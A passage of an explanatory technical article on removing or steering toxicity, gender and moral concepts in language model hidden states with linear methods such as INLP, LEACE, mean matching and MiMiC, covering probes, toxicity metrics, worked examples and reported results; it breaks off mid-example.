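# Erasing Toxicity, Bias and Moral Concepts from Language Models with Linear Methods

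## What does it mean to erase toxicity or morality from a language model?

Concept erasure edits the numbers inside a neural network so that a chosen concept, such as a person's gender or the toxicity of a comment, no longer shows up in them. Belrose and colleagues describe two uses in *LEACE* (2023). One is fairness, such as preventing a classifier from using gender or race. The other is interpretability, where researchers remove a concept and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Linear concept erasure, the simplest and best understood version, edits the numbers with a linear or affine map (a matrix multiplication, possibly with a constant shift). It succeeds when no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited numbers. The best-known methods are INLP, which uses repeated projection, and LEACE, which has a closed formula.

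The appeal of erasing gender from a language model is obvious, but erasing toxicity or the concepts of right and wrong is a stranger goal, because a model presumably needs some representation of them to behave well.

### From a comment to a direction

Take the comment "Only an idiot would believe this", which most raters would label toxic. A language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of numbers that may run to several thousand. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, both parts add their result to the vector instead of replacing it:

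new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. Attention can bring information from "idiot" and the other words to the last word of the comment, so the hidden state there can reflect the whole sentence. After the final layer, the model compares this hidden state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, turns the results into probabilities, and picks the next token. Because the output depends on hidden states, editing them can change what the model writes.

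Do the hidden states carry the label "toxic"? To find out, a researcher collects many labelled comments, runs them through the model, saves a hidden state h for each, and fits a classifier of the form

score = w · h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and a positive score means "toxic". This is a linear probe. Alain and Bengio introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and stressed that probes leave the model itself alone; they only measure how separable the classes are at a given layer. A recent example comes from *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025). There the model answered toxic prompts with up to 64 tokens, the researchers averaged its hidden states over each answer, and they fitted a separate logistic regression for each of 34 layers. A separate toxicity classifier supplied the labels.

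The weights w form a vector in the same space as the hidden states, so they define a direction in that space. An even simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of the non-toxic comments from that of the toxic comments. If the method works, the hidden state for "Only an idiot would believe this" lies further along that direction than the one for "Only a few people would believe this". Linear erasure removes the variation in hidden states along such directions. Steering, a related method, shifts hidden states along them, for example from toxic towards non-toxic.

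All this assumes that models represent concepts as directions, which they do for many concepts, at least roughly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists reported linear representations of sentiment, gender and truthfulness, among other concepts. It also lists counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The survey argues that the claim that a concept is represented linearly only makes sense for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept.

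A probe can also score highly partly by detecting a text's topic or vocabulary. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) recovered toxicity from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, with 86.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Their probes were small neural networks, which can pick up more than a linear probe can. However, a prompt's topic alone predicted its toxicity 71.4% of the time, so knowing only the topic was enough to get more than half of the probes' advantage over guessing. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma-2-2B, a handful of features in the earliest layers that respond to derogatory words largely explained the toxicity probe's confidence. An edit that defeats such a probe may have removed little more than the model's information about whether a text contains words like "idiot".

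A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), warned that it is far from obvious what good probe accuracy implies, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as settled that probes measure only whether information is available. A failed probe can be just as misleading. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99%. The first probes did poorly because of the labels they used, not because the model lacked the information.

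### What the labels measure

In most of this research, toxicity is a classifier's estimate of how people would rate a text. The usual classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelling the training data could mark a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, although the public definition requires both. The service also scores each text in isolation, so "Only an idiot would believe this" gets the same score between old friends as between strangers.

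Researchers disagree about what the toxicity score means. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) read it as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real corpus. The objection seems right. A score of 0.7 could be a probability for text drawn from such an even mix, but not for ordinary text, and it does not mean that seven in ten readers would take offence.

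The score works better as a rough sorting device. Gehman and colleagues rated 100 web documents by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. Agreement fell to 80% on 100 texts written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and erasure experiments have to score machine-written text. The errors also follow a pattern, as when Jigsaw's own early tests found that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A probe fitted to labels like these will learn some of the same mistakes, and erasure will then also remove some of what was wrongly labeled toxic.

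Bias, unlike toxicity, is a difference in treatment between groups, so it usually can't be measured from a single text. Bias in Bios, a standard dataset, labels short biographies with a gender and one of 28 professions. A classifier that guesses the profession is biased if, for example, it recognises female surgeons less often than male ones. In such experiments, researchers erase gender rather than bias itself, hoping that a model that can't tell the groups apart will treat them alike. In toxicity experiments, they erase the undesirable property directly, and there is no obvious equivalent of this hope.

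Moral labels record annotators' judgments of briefly described acts. Annotators mark each act as wrong or acceptable, or say which moral concern it involves, such as harm or fairness. These judgments overlap only partly with toxicity. "I told my grandmother I had posted her letters, and then threw them away" contains no rude words, yet most people would call the act wrong. Conversely, friends can swear at each other affectionately without doing anything wrong.

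### How researchers score a model's output

To test what a model writes, as opposed to what its hidden states contain, most studies use RealToxicityPrompts or something modelled on it. Gehman and colleagues drew 100,000 sentences from English web text, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half serves as the prompt. The model continues it 25 times, by up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores every continuation. Two numbers summarise the result:

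- Expected maximum toxicity: take the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, then average these maxima over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones. Its toxicity probabilities were 0.88 and 0.48.

Both metrics measure the worst case across a prompt's 25 continuations. If every continuation had the same independent chance q of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 1 − (1 − q)²⁵, and a q of 2.6% would produce GPT-2's 0.48. So the figure does not mean that about half of GPT-2's continuations of innocent prompts are toxic. Neither metric measures whether the text makes sense, so a damaged model that writes gibberish can score very well. Careful studies therefore also report fluency and relevance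 to the prompt.

Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years, often without announcing it, so the same text could receive different toxicity scores at different times. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) reports that rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023 reduced the number of toxic prompts from 21,744 to 11,676. Rescoring the same outputs from one detoxification method lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. Anyone who compared new scores with published ones could have mistaken that drop for an improvement in the method.

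As of early December 2026 Perspective is still in service, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers no help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to rescore text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million text snippets as a fixed reference. These help with old datasets but not with new model output. The most used open replacement, Detoxify, which Simai and colleagues already use, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits much the same idea of toxicity.

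### Four abilities

"Toxicity" in a model can refer to at least four abilities, and an edit might damage one and spare another.

A model *recognises* toxicity if it can tell the idiot comment from a polite one. Researchers test this with a probe or by asking the model, and the two tests can disagree because the probe may pick up information that the model never uses in its answers. A model can *produce* toxicity if it can write an insult when the context calls for one, for example in a villain's dialogue. *Avoiding* toxicity is more of a tendency than a skill, and a model shows it by continuing without abuse when the prompt invites abuse. Expected maximum toxicity cannot separate avoiding toxicity from being unable to produce it, because a model that can write insults but doesn't could score as low as one that can't. Finally, a model may *judge* toxicity to be wrong. Asked whether it would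 be acceptable to post the comment under a stranger's photograph, it answers no, perhaps with a reason.

Recognizing and producing toxic text probably draw on some of the same knowledge. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compared models of about a billion parameters that had or had not seen toxic text in pretraining, and linear probes predicted toxicity more accurately from the models that had. Exposure to toxic text can also make a model's output more toxic. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents, and its expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts rose from 0.51 to 0.69; further training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 0.37. The two studies used different models and different stages of training, so they make shared knowledge a reasonable guess but don't prove it. If the guess is right, an edit aimed at one ability may well affect the other.

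### If the information goes, does the behaviour stay?

Erasing a model's information about a value could directly test whether behaviour that accords with the value depends on that information, which is otherwise hard to determine. A model might avoid insults because it detects that a continuation would be insulting and lowers its probability. Or training might have made polite continuations likely in most contexts, without any such check. Erasing toxicity should disturb the good behaviour in the first case, but might do nothing in the second.

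*LEACE* provides the logic of the test. A model's output can depend on a concept only if its hidden states carry information about that concept, so the model cannot use the concept once that information is removed. The paper states that this argument holds only if the classifiers that fail to find the concept are expressive enough relative to the model. Linear classifiers are much simpler than a language model, whose later layers are nonlinear and might still use a concept that no linear probe can find. In that case, good behaviour after erasure would show very little about whether the behaviour depends on the concept.

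If erasure works at least partly, one prediction is that the model's output becomes less toxic, because its hidden states have lost some of the information that made toxic words likely. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in *Representation Surgery*. They say that a model without the concept may be unable to tell toxic from non-toxic text and so could produce toxic text more often, which is why they consider steering the better tool. Which prediction is right depends on whether the model was using the information to write toxic text or to avoid it, and this can't be determined from a probe's accuracy.

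## How do INLP and LEACE remove a concept?

Every linear erasure method must specify how to measure the amount of a concept in a hidden state and what to subtract to remove it. INLP uses a linear probe for both. LEACE also measures with a probe, in effect, but it subtracts along the line between the class means, so a single LEACE edit can do what takes INLP dozens of rounds.

### INLP: train, project, repeat

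INLP, or iterative nullspace projection, is the older method. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Null It Out*, mainly to remove gender from word vectors and from text classifiers. For toxicity it would work as follows, with x for a hidden state:

1. Train a linear probe on the hidden states of labelled comments to get its direction w.
2. Remove each hidden state's component along that direction: new x = x − w (w · x)/(w · w).
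3. Train a new probe on the edited hidden states and remove its direction as well.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

After step 2, w · x is zero for every comment, so the first probe gives them all the same score. The vectors for which w · x = 0 form the nullspace of w, which gives the method its name. Each new probe direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, and the final matrix combines all the projections. This matrix can be applied to the hidden states of any new text, and the text doesn't need a label.

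INLP rarely removes a concept in one round. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. They took the 7,500 words furthest towards "he", the 7,500 furthest towards "she" and 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear probe separated the male words from the female ones perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and to 49.3%, about chance, after 35. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as "woman" minus "man", reduced accuracy only to 80.7%. They trained 300 probes to remove gender from biographies encoded by BERT, an early Google language model.

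Removing the first probe's direction can leave enough of the concept for a second probe to detect. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state carries the concept plus some noise, and another carries only the same noise. A good probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction tilts away from the line that joins the two class means. Projecting out the tilted direction leaves part of the difference between the means, which the next probe detects.

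The tilt can be large in a language model. For the classic linear classifier, Fisher's discriminant, the probe direction matches the difference between the means only if the hidden states within each class vary equally in all directions. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) notes that this variation is far from equal in spaces of about 4,000 dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues mostly used support vector machines, which add another problem because they look for the widest gap between two classes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that the outermost points of each class determine this gap, while the many points further inside may have no influence. The two classes can therefore remain easy to separate after the probe direction is projected out, if most of their points are well away from the gap.

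Each round of INLP removes one dimension for a two-way label but can remove about one per class when there are more classes, and the total grows quickly. When *LEACE* compared the methods on part-of-speech tags in BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) needed 779 INLP projections to erase 41 kinds of grammatical relation from BERT, but only 41 with either mean projection or LEACE. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 9% after INLP, and to 87% after LEACE.

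INLP's extra projections can improve word vectors' scores for reasons unrelated to gender. When INLP removed gender from GloVe vectors, the agreement between their word similarities and human judgments rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues saw no such gain when they removed gender with one well-chosen projection, but the gain appeared when they added random projections. Many of INLP's later rounds therefore probably amount to removing directions more or less at random.

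### Equal means are enough

For linear probes to fail, an edit must achieve linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess. *LEACE* measures "better" by the expected loss, the average penalty for wrong or overconfident predictions, and requires the condition to hold for every convex loss. A convex loss has a graph that is straight or curves upwards like a bowl. The standard losses for logistic regression, least squares and support vector machines are all convex.

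The paper's main theorem is that hidden states linearly guard a concept if and only if every class has the same mean. For toxicity, the average hidden state of the toxic comments must equal that of the non-toxic ones. Equivalently, no coordinate of the hidden state covaries with the label.

One half of the proof is short. Take any linear predictor s(x) = a · x + c and any convex loss L(s, label). Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Among the toxic comments, therefore,

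average of L(s(x), toxic) ≥ L(average of s(x), toxic)

Because s is linear, the average score is the score of the average hidden state. The same holds for the non-toxic comments. If both classes have the same mean μ, both average scores equal s(μ), and the expected loss over all comments is at least

P(toxic) · L(s(μ), toxic) + P(non-toxic) · L(s(μ), non-toxic)

This is the loss of a predictor that ignores the comment and always outputs s(μ), so no linear predictor can do better than the best constant one.

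For the other half, suppose the means differ. The best constant prediction is p, the share of toxic comments. At that prediction, the slope of the expected logistic loss with respect to the probe's weights is −p(1 − p) times the toxic mean minus the non-toxic mean. This is not zero, so giving the probe a small weight along that difference lowers its loss, and the constant prediction is not optimal.

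By the theorem, a linear or affine edit achieves guardedness if and only if its matrix sends δ, the difference between the two class means, to zero. INLP therefore succeeds only once the probe directions it has removed span a space containing δ. It can take so long because no step targets δ itself. With k classes, the differences between the means span at most k − 1 dimensions, which explains the 17 dimensions for 18 part-of-speech tags.

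### Mean projection and SAL

The simplest way to make the means equal is to project out δ directly:

new x = x − δ (δ · x)/(δ · δ)

Haghighatkhah and colleagues call this mean projection. In their comparison on gender in GloVe, one such projection achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports the same effect in language models. Its probes for hallucination had an average AUROC of 0.928, which fell to 0.499 without the mean difference. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

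*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) extends the idea to labels with several classes or dimensions, using a method called spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL computes the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of the hidden state and those of the label. A singular value decomposition of this matrix ranks directions in the hidden state by how strongly they covary with the label. SAL projects out the top k directions, with k chosen by how sharply the strength drops. If k covers every direction with non-zero covariance, SAL guarantees linear guardedness. For a single binary label, there is only one such direction, δ, and SAL is the same as mean projection.

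On GloVe, however, Shao and colleagues found that removing only the strongest direction left a linear classifier at perfect accuracy, while removing the two strongest lowered it to 50.2%. Perhaps they coded the two genders as separate label coordinates and did not centre the vectors. The strongest direction would then mostly reflect the average of all the word vectors, which has nothing to do with gender.

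Mean projection is a zero projection, because it sets the component along δ to zero. Hidden states often sit far from the origin, so this can move them a long way. Suppose that toxic comments average 51 along δ and non-toxic ones average 49. A zero projection moves both groups by about 50 units to equalise means that were 2 apart. Moving both groups to 50 would defeat a linear probe just as well, while giving the model's later layers inputs much closer to those they normally receive.

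### The LEACE formula

LEACE looks for the smallest edit that makes the class means equal. "Smallest" refers to the mean squared distance between the original and the edited hidden states. The solution is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[x])

Here E[x] is the mean over all hidden states, W is the whitening matrix, P is an orthogonal projection (one that drops perpendicularly onto a subspace), and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Reading from right to left:

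- **Centre.** Subtract the overall mean, so that the edit leaves this mean where it was.
- **Whiten.** Multiply by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. Afterwards the data vary equally in all directions, and no two coordinates are correlated.
- **Project.** Keep only the part that lies along the whitened differences between the class means. With two classes, this is a single direction.
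- **Unwhiten.** Multiply by W⁺ to return that part to the original coordinates, and subtract it from x.

Whitening removes the correlations that tilt a probe. In whitened coordinates, a least-squares probe points along the difference between the means, and an ordinary perpendicular projection is the best possible edit. *MidSteer* (2026) similarly proves that projecting out a concept's direction is identical to LEACE when the data already have zero mean and identity covariance.

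For two classes the formula simplifies. Let w be the direction of a least-squares probe, which equals the inverse covariance matrix times δ, and let μ be the overall mean. The three methods then differ only in which direction they measure and which they subtract:

- INLP, one round: x − w (w · x)/(w · w)
- Mean projection: x − δ (δ · x)/(δ · δ)
- LEACE: x − δ (w · (x − μ))/(w · δ)

LEACE needs only means and covariances, so it can process hidden states batch by batch without storing them. It also works with continuous labels, such as Perspective's toxicity scores, although the guarantee then covers only predictors judged by squared error.

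### A two-dimensional example

Suppose hidden states have just two coordinates. Half of the comments are toxic, with mean (1, 0), and half are non-toxic, with mean (−1, 0). The overall mean is (0, 0). Over all comments together, the covariance matrix is

[[2, 1], [1, 2]]

so each coordinate has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. The means differ only in the first coordinate, but the second coordinate helps to predict the first.

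Whitening moves a comment at (3, 2) to about (1.94, 0.94), and moves the direction (1, 0) between the means to about (0.79, −0.21). The projection of the whitened comment onto the whitened direction is exactly 2 times that direction vector. Unwhitening turns this projection into (2, 0), and subtracting that from (3, 2) leaves (1, 2). By the same calculation, LEACE maps any point (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂).

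The best linear guess of x₁ from x₂ is x₂/2, because their covariance is half the variance of x₂. LEACE keeps this guess and removes the rest of x₁. An orthogonal projection sets x₁ to zero, so it also removes the guess, even though the guess contains no linear information about toxicity.

INLP first fits a least-squares probe, which points along (2, −1) because subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels noise in the first. Projecting out this direction shrinks the difference between the class means but does not eliminate it. INLP therefore needs a second round, which in two dimensions removes everything that is left.

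| Edit | (3, 2) becomes | Class means afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1.4, 2.8) | (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4) | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | both (0, 0) | 4 |
| Mean projection or SAL | (0, 2) | both (0, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (1, 2) | both (0, 0) | 1.5 |

Both methods make the two means equal. LEACE maps (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0, 0), because its result depends only on the second coordinate, which is zero for both. Mean projection does the same by deleting the first coordinate. The mean squared change for LEACE is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. For mean projection, it is the variance of x₁, which is 2.

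An even smaller edit is possible if each comment's label is known. Subtracting (1, 0) from every toxic comment and adding it to every non-toxic one equalises the means with a mean squared change of only 1. *LEACE* calls this Oracle LEACE. It is useful for analysing a labelled dataset, but not for editing a model's hidden states on new text.

Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can make a hidden state longer, as when (0, 2) becomes (1, 2). When every layer of a network was edited, this growth sometimes compounded until the computation failed. The paper's remedy is to mix the LEACE matrix with the SAL matrix in the proportion that stops the total variance from growing. Any such mixture still sends δ to zero, so it guarantees guardedness.

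### What the guarantee covers

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, convex losses and the distribution of hidden states used to fit the edit. Nonlinear classifiers, including the model's own later layers, may still recover the concept. The limits to convex losses and to that distribution are easier to overlook.

Accuracy, for instance, is not a convex loss. Suppose that along some direction three quarters of the toxic comments are at −1 and the rest at 3, while three quarters of the non-toxic comments are at 1 and the rest at −3. Both classes have a mean of 0, so the data are linearly guarded. Yet labelling everything below zero as toxic is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its best fit to such data is a constant. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe the same weakness as sensitivity to outliers, since a few extreme points can move a class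 mean away from most of the class. They proposed using a kind of median instead, but found that it took too much computation in high dimensions.

New data pose a more practical problem. A researcher estimates the class means from a sample, and any error in the estimate leaves part of the true difference behind. He, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the size of this remainder in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. In whitened coordinates, its squared length is roughly

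(d − 1)/(n p(1 − p))

where d is the number of dimensions, n the number of examples and p the share of positive ones. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 balanced comments, their formula allows a probe to reach an AUROC of up to about 0.82 on new comments. With a million comments the ceiling falls to about 0.54. A real probe would do worse than the ceiling, because it has to estimate the leftover direction from data of its own.

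Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. They generated 1,024-dimensional data in which a single coordinate determined the label, so removing one direction could erase the concept completely. New probes reached an AUROC of 0.881 after mean projection fitted on 100 examples, and 0.572 after mean projection fitted on 8,000.

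Testing an edit on the data used to fit it is pointless. LEACE makes a fully trained logistic probe output a constant on that data, so the AUROC is 0.5 by construction. Researchers who report chance-level probe results should say whether they tested the probes on fresh examples.

Guardedness is also a property of the whole population, so a concept can remain readable within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that in biographies, gender might be guarded across all professions but still detectable among nurses. They therefore trained each round's probe on the members of one randomly chosen profession. A later proof by He and colleagues shows that if the concept is correlated with some other label, no edit can guard it both overall and within each value of that label unless it also destroys all linear information about the label.

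One test of this used chest X-rays, where chest tubes are much more common in patients with a collapsed lung. After LEACE removed information about chest tubes from the embeddings of three image models, linear probes could still detect the tubes to some extent among patients with the same diagnosis, with AUROCs of about 0.6 on new patients. Toxicity is correlated with topic, so an edit fitted on comments on many topics might likewise leave toxicity detectable among comments on a single topic, such as immigration. Removing it there too would require fitting the edit within each topic.

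### Rounds do not count dimensions

The number of rounds INLP needs to remove a concept depends on the coordinates in which the data are written, as Jin and colleagues proved in August 2026. So if INLP needs 35 rounds to remove gender, it doesn't follow that the vectors encode gender in about 35 dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues drew this kind of conclusion when they wrote that "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace, and researchers have since used similar counts to estimate how many dimensions a video model uses to represent a physical variable.

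The example above shows why. Suppose we replace the first coordinate with y = x₁ − x₂/2 and keep x₂. This loses no information, because x₁ = y + x₂/2. But y and x₂ are uncorrelated, so a least-squares probe now points along y, and INLP finishes in one round instead of two. It also makes the same edit as LEACE, since setting y to zero means setting x₁ to x₂/2 in the original coordinates.

Jin and colleagues prove the general version with two independent, normally distributed numbers, S and N. The label depends only on whether S is positive, and the data consist of the pair (S + aN, N). INLP with least-squares probes takes one round if a is zero and two otherwise, although removing one direction is always enough to remove the label. For concepts with r components, the number of removed dimensions similarly rises from r to 2r. In a simulation with eight dimensions and a two-component concept,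 INLP removed two directions in the original coordinates and all eight in every stretched version they tried.

In theory, even a very small value of a adds a round, but it leaves little signal for that round to remove. With 4,000 examples and a realistic stopping rule, the researchers' simulated runs all stopped after one round when a was 0 or 0.25, and all needed at least two when a was 0.5 or more. The effect also appeared in real features from the video model V-JEPA2. After ten rounds, probes for whether a hand was touching an object had an average AUROC of 0.665. When the researchers stretched the features before erasing, the average was 0.776, so the same number of rounds had removed less.

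INLP may still erase the concept it targets. But if toxicity takes 40 rounds to remove from one model and 10 from another, the models' hidden states may just have different correlations, or the researchers may have used different probes or stopping rules. The difference does not necessarily mean that the first model represents toxicity in a more complex or distributed way.

Rotating the coordinates does not change the result. LEACE measures distances using the data's covariance, so stretching the coordinates does not change its result either. The number of directions LEACE removes does not indicate how complex a concept is, because it removes exactly one direction for any binary label whose class means differ, whether the label is toxicity or the presence of a comma.

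## Should erasing toxicity make a model's output less toxic or more?

LEACE gives toxic and non-toxic text the same average hidden state, but this doesn't guarantee that a model will write less toxic text. Singh and colleagues warn that the model "could potentially generate toxic text at a higher rate", because it may need the erased distinction to choose non-toxic text, which is what people want it to write.

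They therefore prefer steering. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that detoxification should suppress toxic output but leave the model's knowledge of toxic language intact. Its researchers steered a small Gemma chat model, then asked it about the history of a swear word, or why racial slurs cause harm. They read the answers themselves and found them much like the unsteered model's, except that some swear words were censored or garbled.

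### Mean matching and MiMiC

Singh and colleagues derive two steering maps. Both apply an affine map to toxic hidden states and leave non-toxic ones unchanged. Each makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that meets a given condition. Let μₜ and μₙ be the mean hidden states of toxic and non-toxic text.

The first map, mean matching, only has to give the edited toxic states the mean μₙ. The solution adds the same vector to every toxic state:

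new x = x + (μₙ − μₜ)

The paper proves this with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter argument. Any edit that meets the condition changes the toxic states by μₙ − μₜ on average. The mean squared change equals the squared length of this average plus the variance of the changes around it. The first term is fixed, so the mean squared change is smallest when the variance is zero, which happens when every state changes by the same vector. Researchers were already adding such vectors because it worked, and the proof justified the practice.

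The second map is MiMiC, short for "minimally modified counterfactuals". It also has to give the edited toxic states the same covariance matrix as the non-toxic ones, so that they spread out around their mean in the same way. With Σₜ and Σₙ for the two covariance matrices, the map has the form

new x = μₙ + A (x − μₜ), where A Σₜ Aᵀ = Σₙ

MiMiC subtracts the toxic mean, multiplies what is left by a matrix A, and adds the non-toxic mean. In one dimension, A is the non-toxic standard deviation divided by the toxic one. Suppose toxic states have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and non-toxic states have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A toxic state at 9 is two standard deviations above its mean. Mean matching moves it to 5, while MiMiC moves it to 3, which is two standard deviations above the non-toxic mean.

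The covariance condition alone doesn't determine A, although a remark in the paper's proof suggests that it does. In the example, A = −1/2 would produce the right spread as well, by also flipping the states around their mean, and would send 9 to −1. The requirement that the change be small rules this out. For any A that meets the condition, the mean squared change to the toxic states is

|μₙ − μₜ|² + tr Σₜ + tr Σₙ − 2 tr(A Σₜ)

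where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on A, so the best map makes tr(A Σₜ) as large as possible. The solution is the symmetric matrix

A = Σₜ^(−1/2) (Σₜ^(1/2) Σₙ Σₜ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₜ^(−1/2)

If both groups of hidden states are normally distributed, this also moves one distribution onto the other with the smallest possible average squared distance, a classic result from optimal transport theory.

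With correct labels, steering by mean matching makes the two class means equal, so a linear probe would fail afterwards, just as it does after erasure. Steering therefore removes the same linear information as erasure, which weakens the argument that erasure is risky because it removes the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text. The difference is that LEACE puts the shared mean at the average of all text, while steering puts it at the average of non-toxic text.

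Nonlinear probes can still detect toxicity after steering. Simai and colleagues trained small neural networks on steered hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B. After mean matching, the networks identified toxic prompts with 99.2% accuracy, compared with 86.8% before any edit, which suggests that the shift itself left a detectable mark on the states it moved. After MiMiC, accuracy was 71.3%, about what the networks could achieve from a prompt's topic alone. It rose to 84.9% when the researchers first applied the MiMiC map in reverse, so steering had hidden much of the information without destroying it.

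### What steering did to GPT-2

In 2024, Singh and colleagues tested both maps on GPT-2 large. They fitted the maps to a balanced set of comments with human toxicity labels, using the hidden state at each comment's last token. They edited the model's last hidden state at every step of generation, but only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. This rule is a simple toxicity detector, and it worked better than a trained classifier.

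The model continued 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity. To check whether the edit damaged the model, the researchers also measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better. They used the larger GPT-2 XL to measure the perplexity of the continuations, and they measured the edited model's own perplexity on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2. An appendix reports the results of editing every hidden state instead of only those near the toxic mean.

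| Edit | States edited | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean matching | near toxic mean | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| MiMiC | near toxic mean | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean matching | all | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| MiMiC | all | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

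Both maps reduced toxicity but made the text somewhat less fluent. MiMiC did better than mean matching, but when it edited every state, the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Other methods did better still, including one that combines the model with separately trained "expert" and "anti-expert" models and had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.21. Unlike the steering maps, the other methods in the comparison needed either extra training or gradient calculations during generation.

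Mean matching on all states adds the same vector to every hidden state. This removes no information, since both class means move together and subtracting the vector would undo the edit. Yet expected maximum toxicity fell to 0.28, further than when the edit moved only the states near the toxic mean. In this experiment, reducing toxicity did not require removing information; moving the hidden states was enough.

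LEACE is missing from the main results and the appendix. Singh and colleagues included it in an experiment on gender bias in biographies, but they never measured how toxic a model's output is after erasure. Their warning is therefore a conjecture, and the experiment shows only that steering works.

Steering has since worked on newer models too. Simai and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results with Detoxify. They adjusted the strength of each method so the continuations stayed about equally relevant to their prompts. Mean matching lowered the toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.095 and raised perplexity from 3.4 to 3.7. MiMiC lowered toxicity further, to 0.078, with a perplexity of 3.9. At a higher strength, MiMiC lowered toxicity to 0.018 but more than doubled the original perplexity. They didn't test LEACE on generated text either.

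*GAPS* (2026) refines the idea of steering only when necessary by adding gates that switch steering on when the text so far contains toxic content. On the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, gated steering preserved substantially more of the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than steering everywhere did at the same level of toxicity. On a smaller Qwen model, the gates made little difference to this score.

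### The same component set to three different values

An invented example shows how erasure could make output both less toxic and more toxic. A model's last hidden state determines the scores of possible next tokens, so one component of that state can add to the log-odds of a toxic word. If the word has probability p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

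Suppose one component of the hidden state adds 5 to the log-odds of a toxic word after toxic prompts and 1 after benign prompts, and the rest of the hidden state contributes −8. Suppose also that half of the prompts used to fit the edits are toxic.

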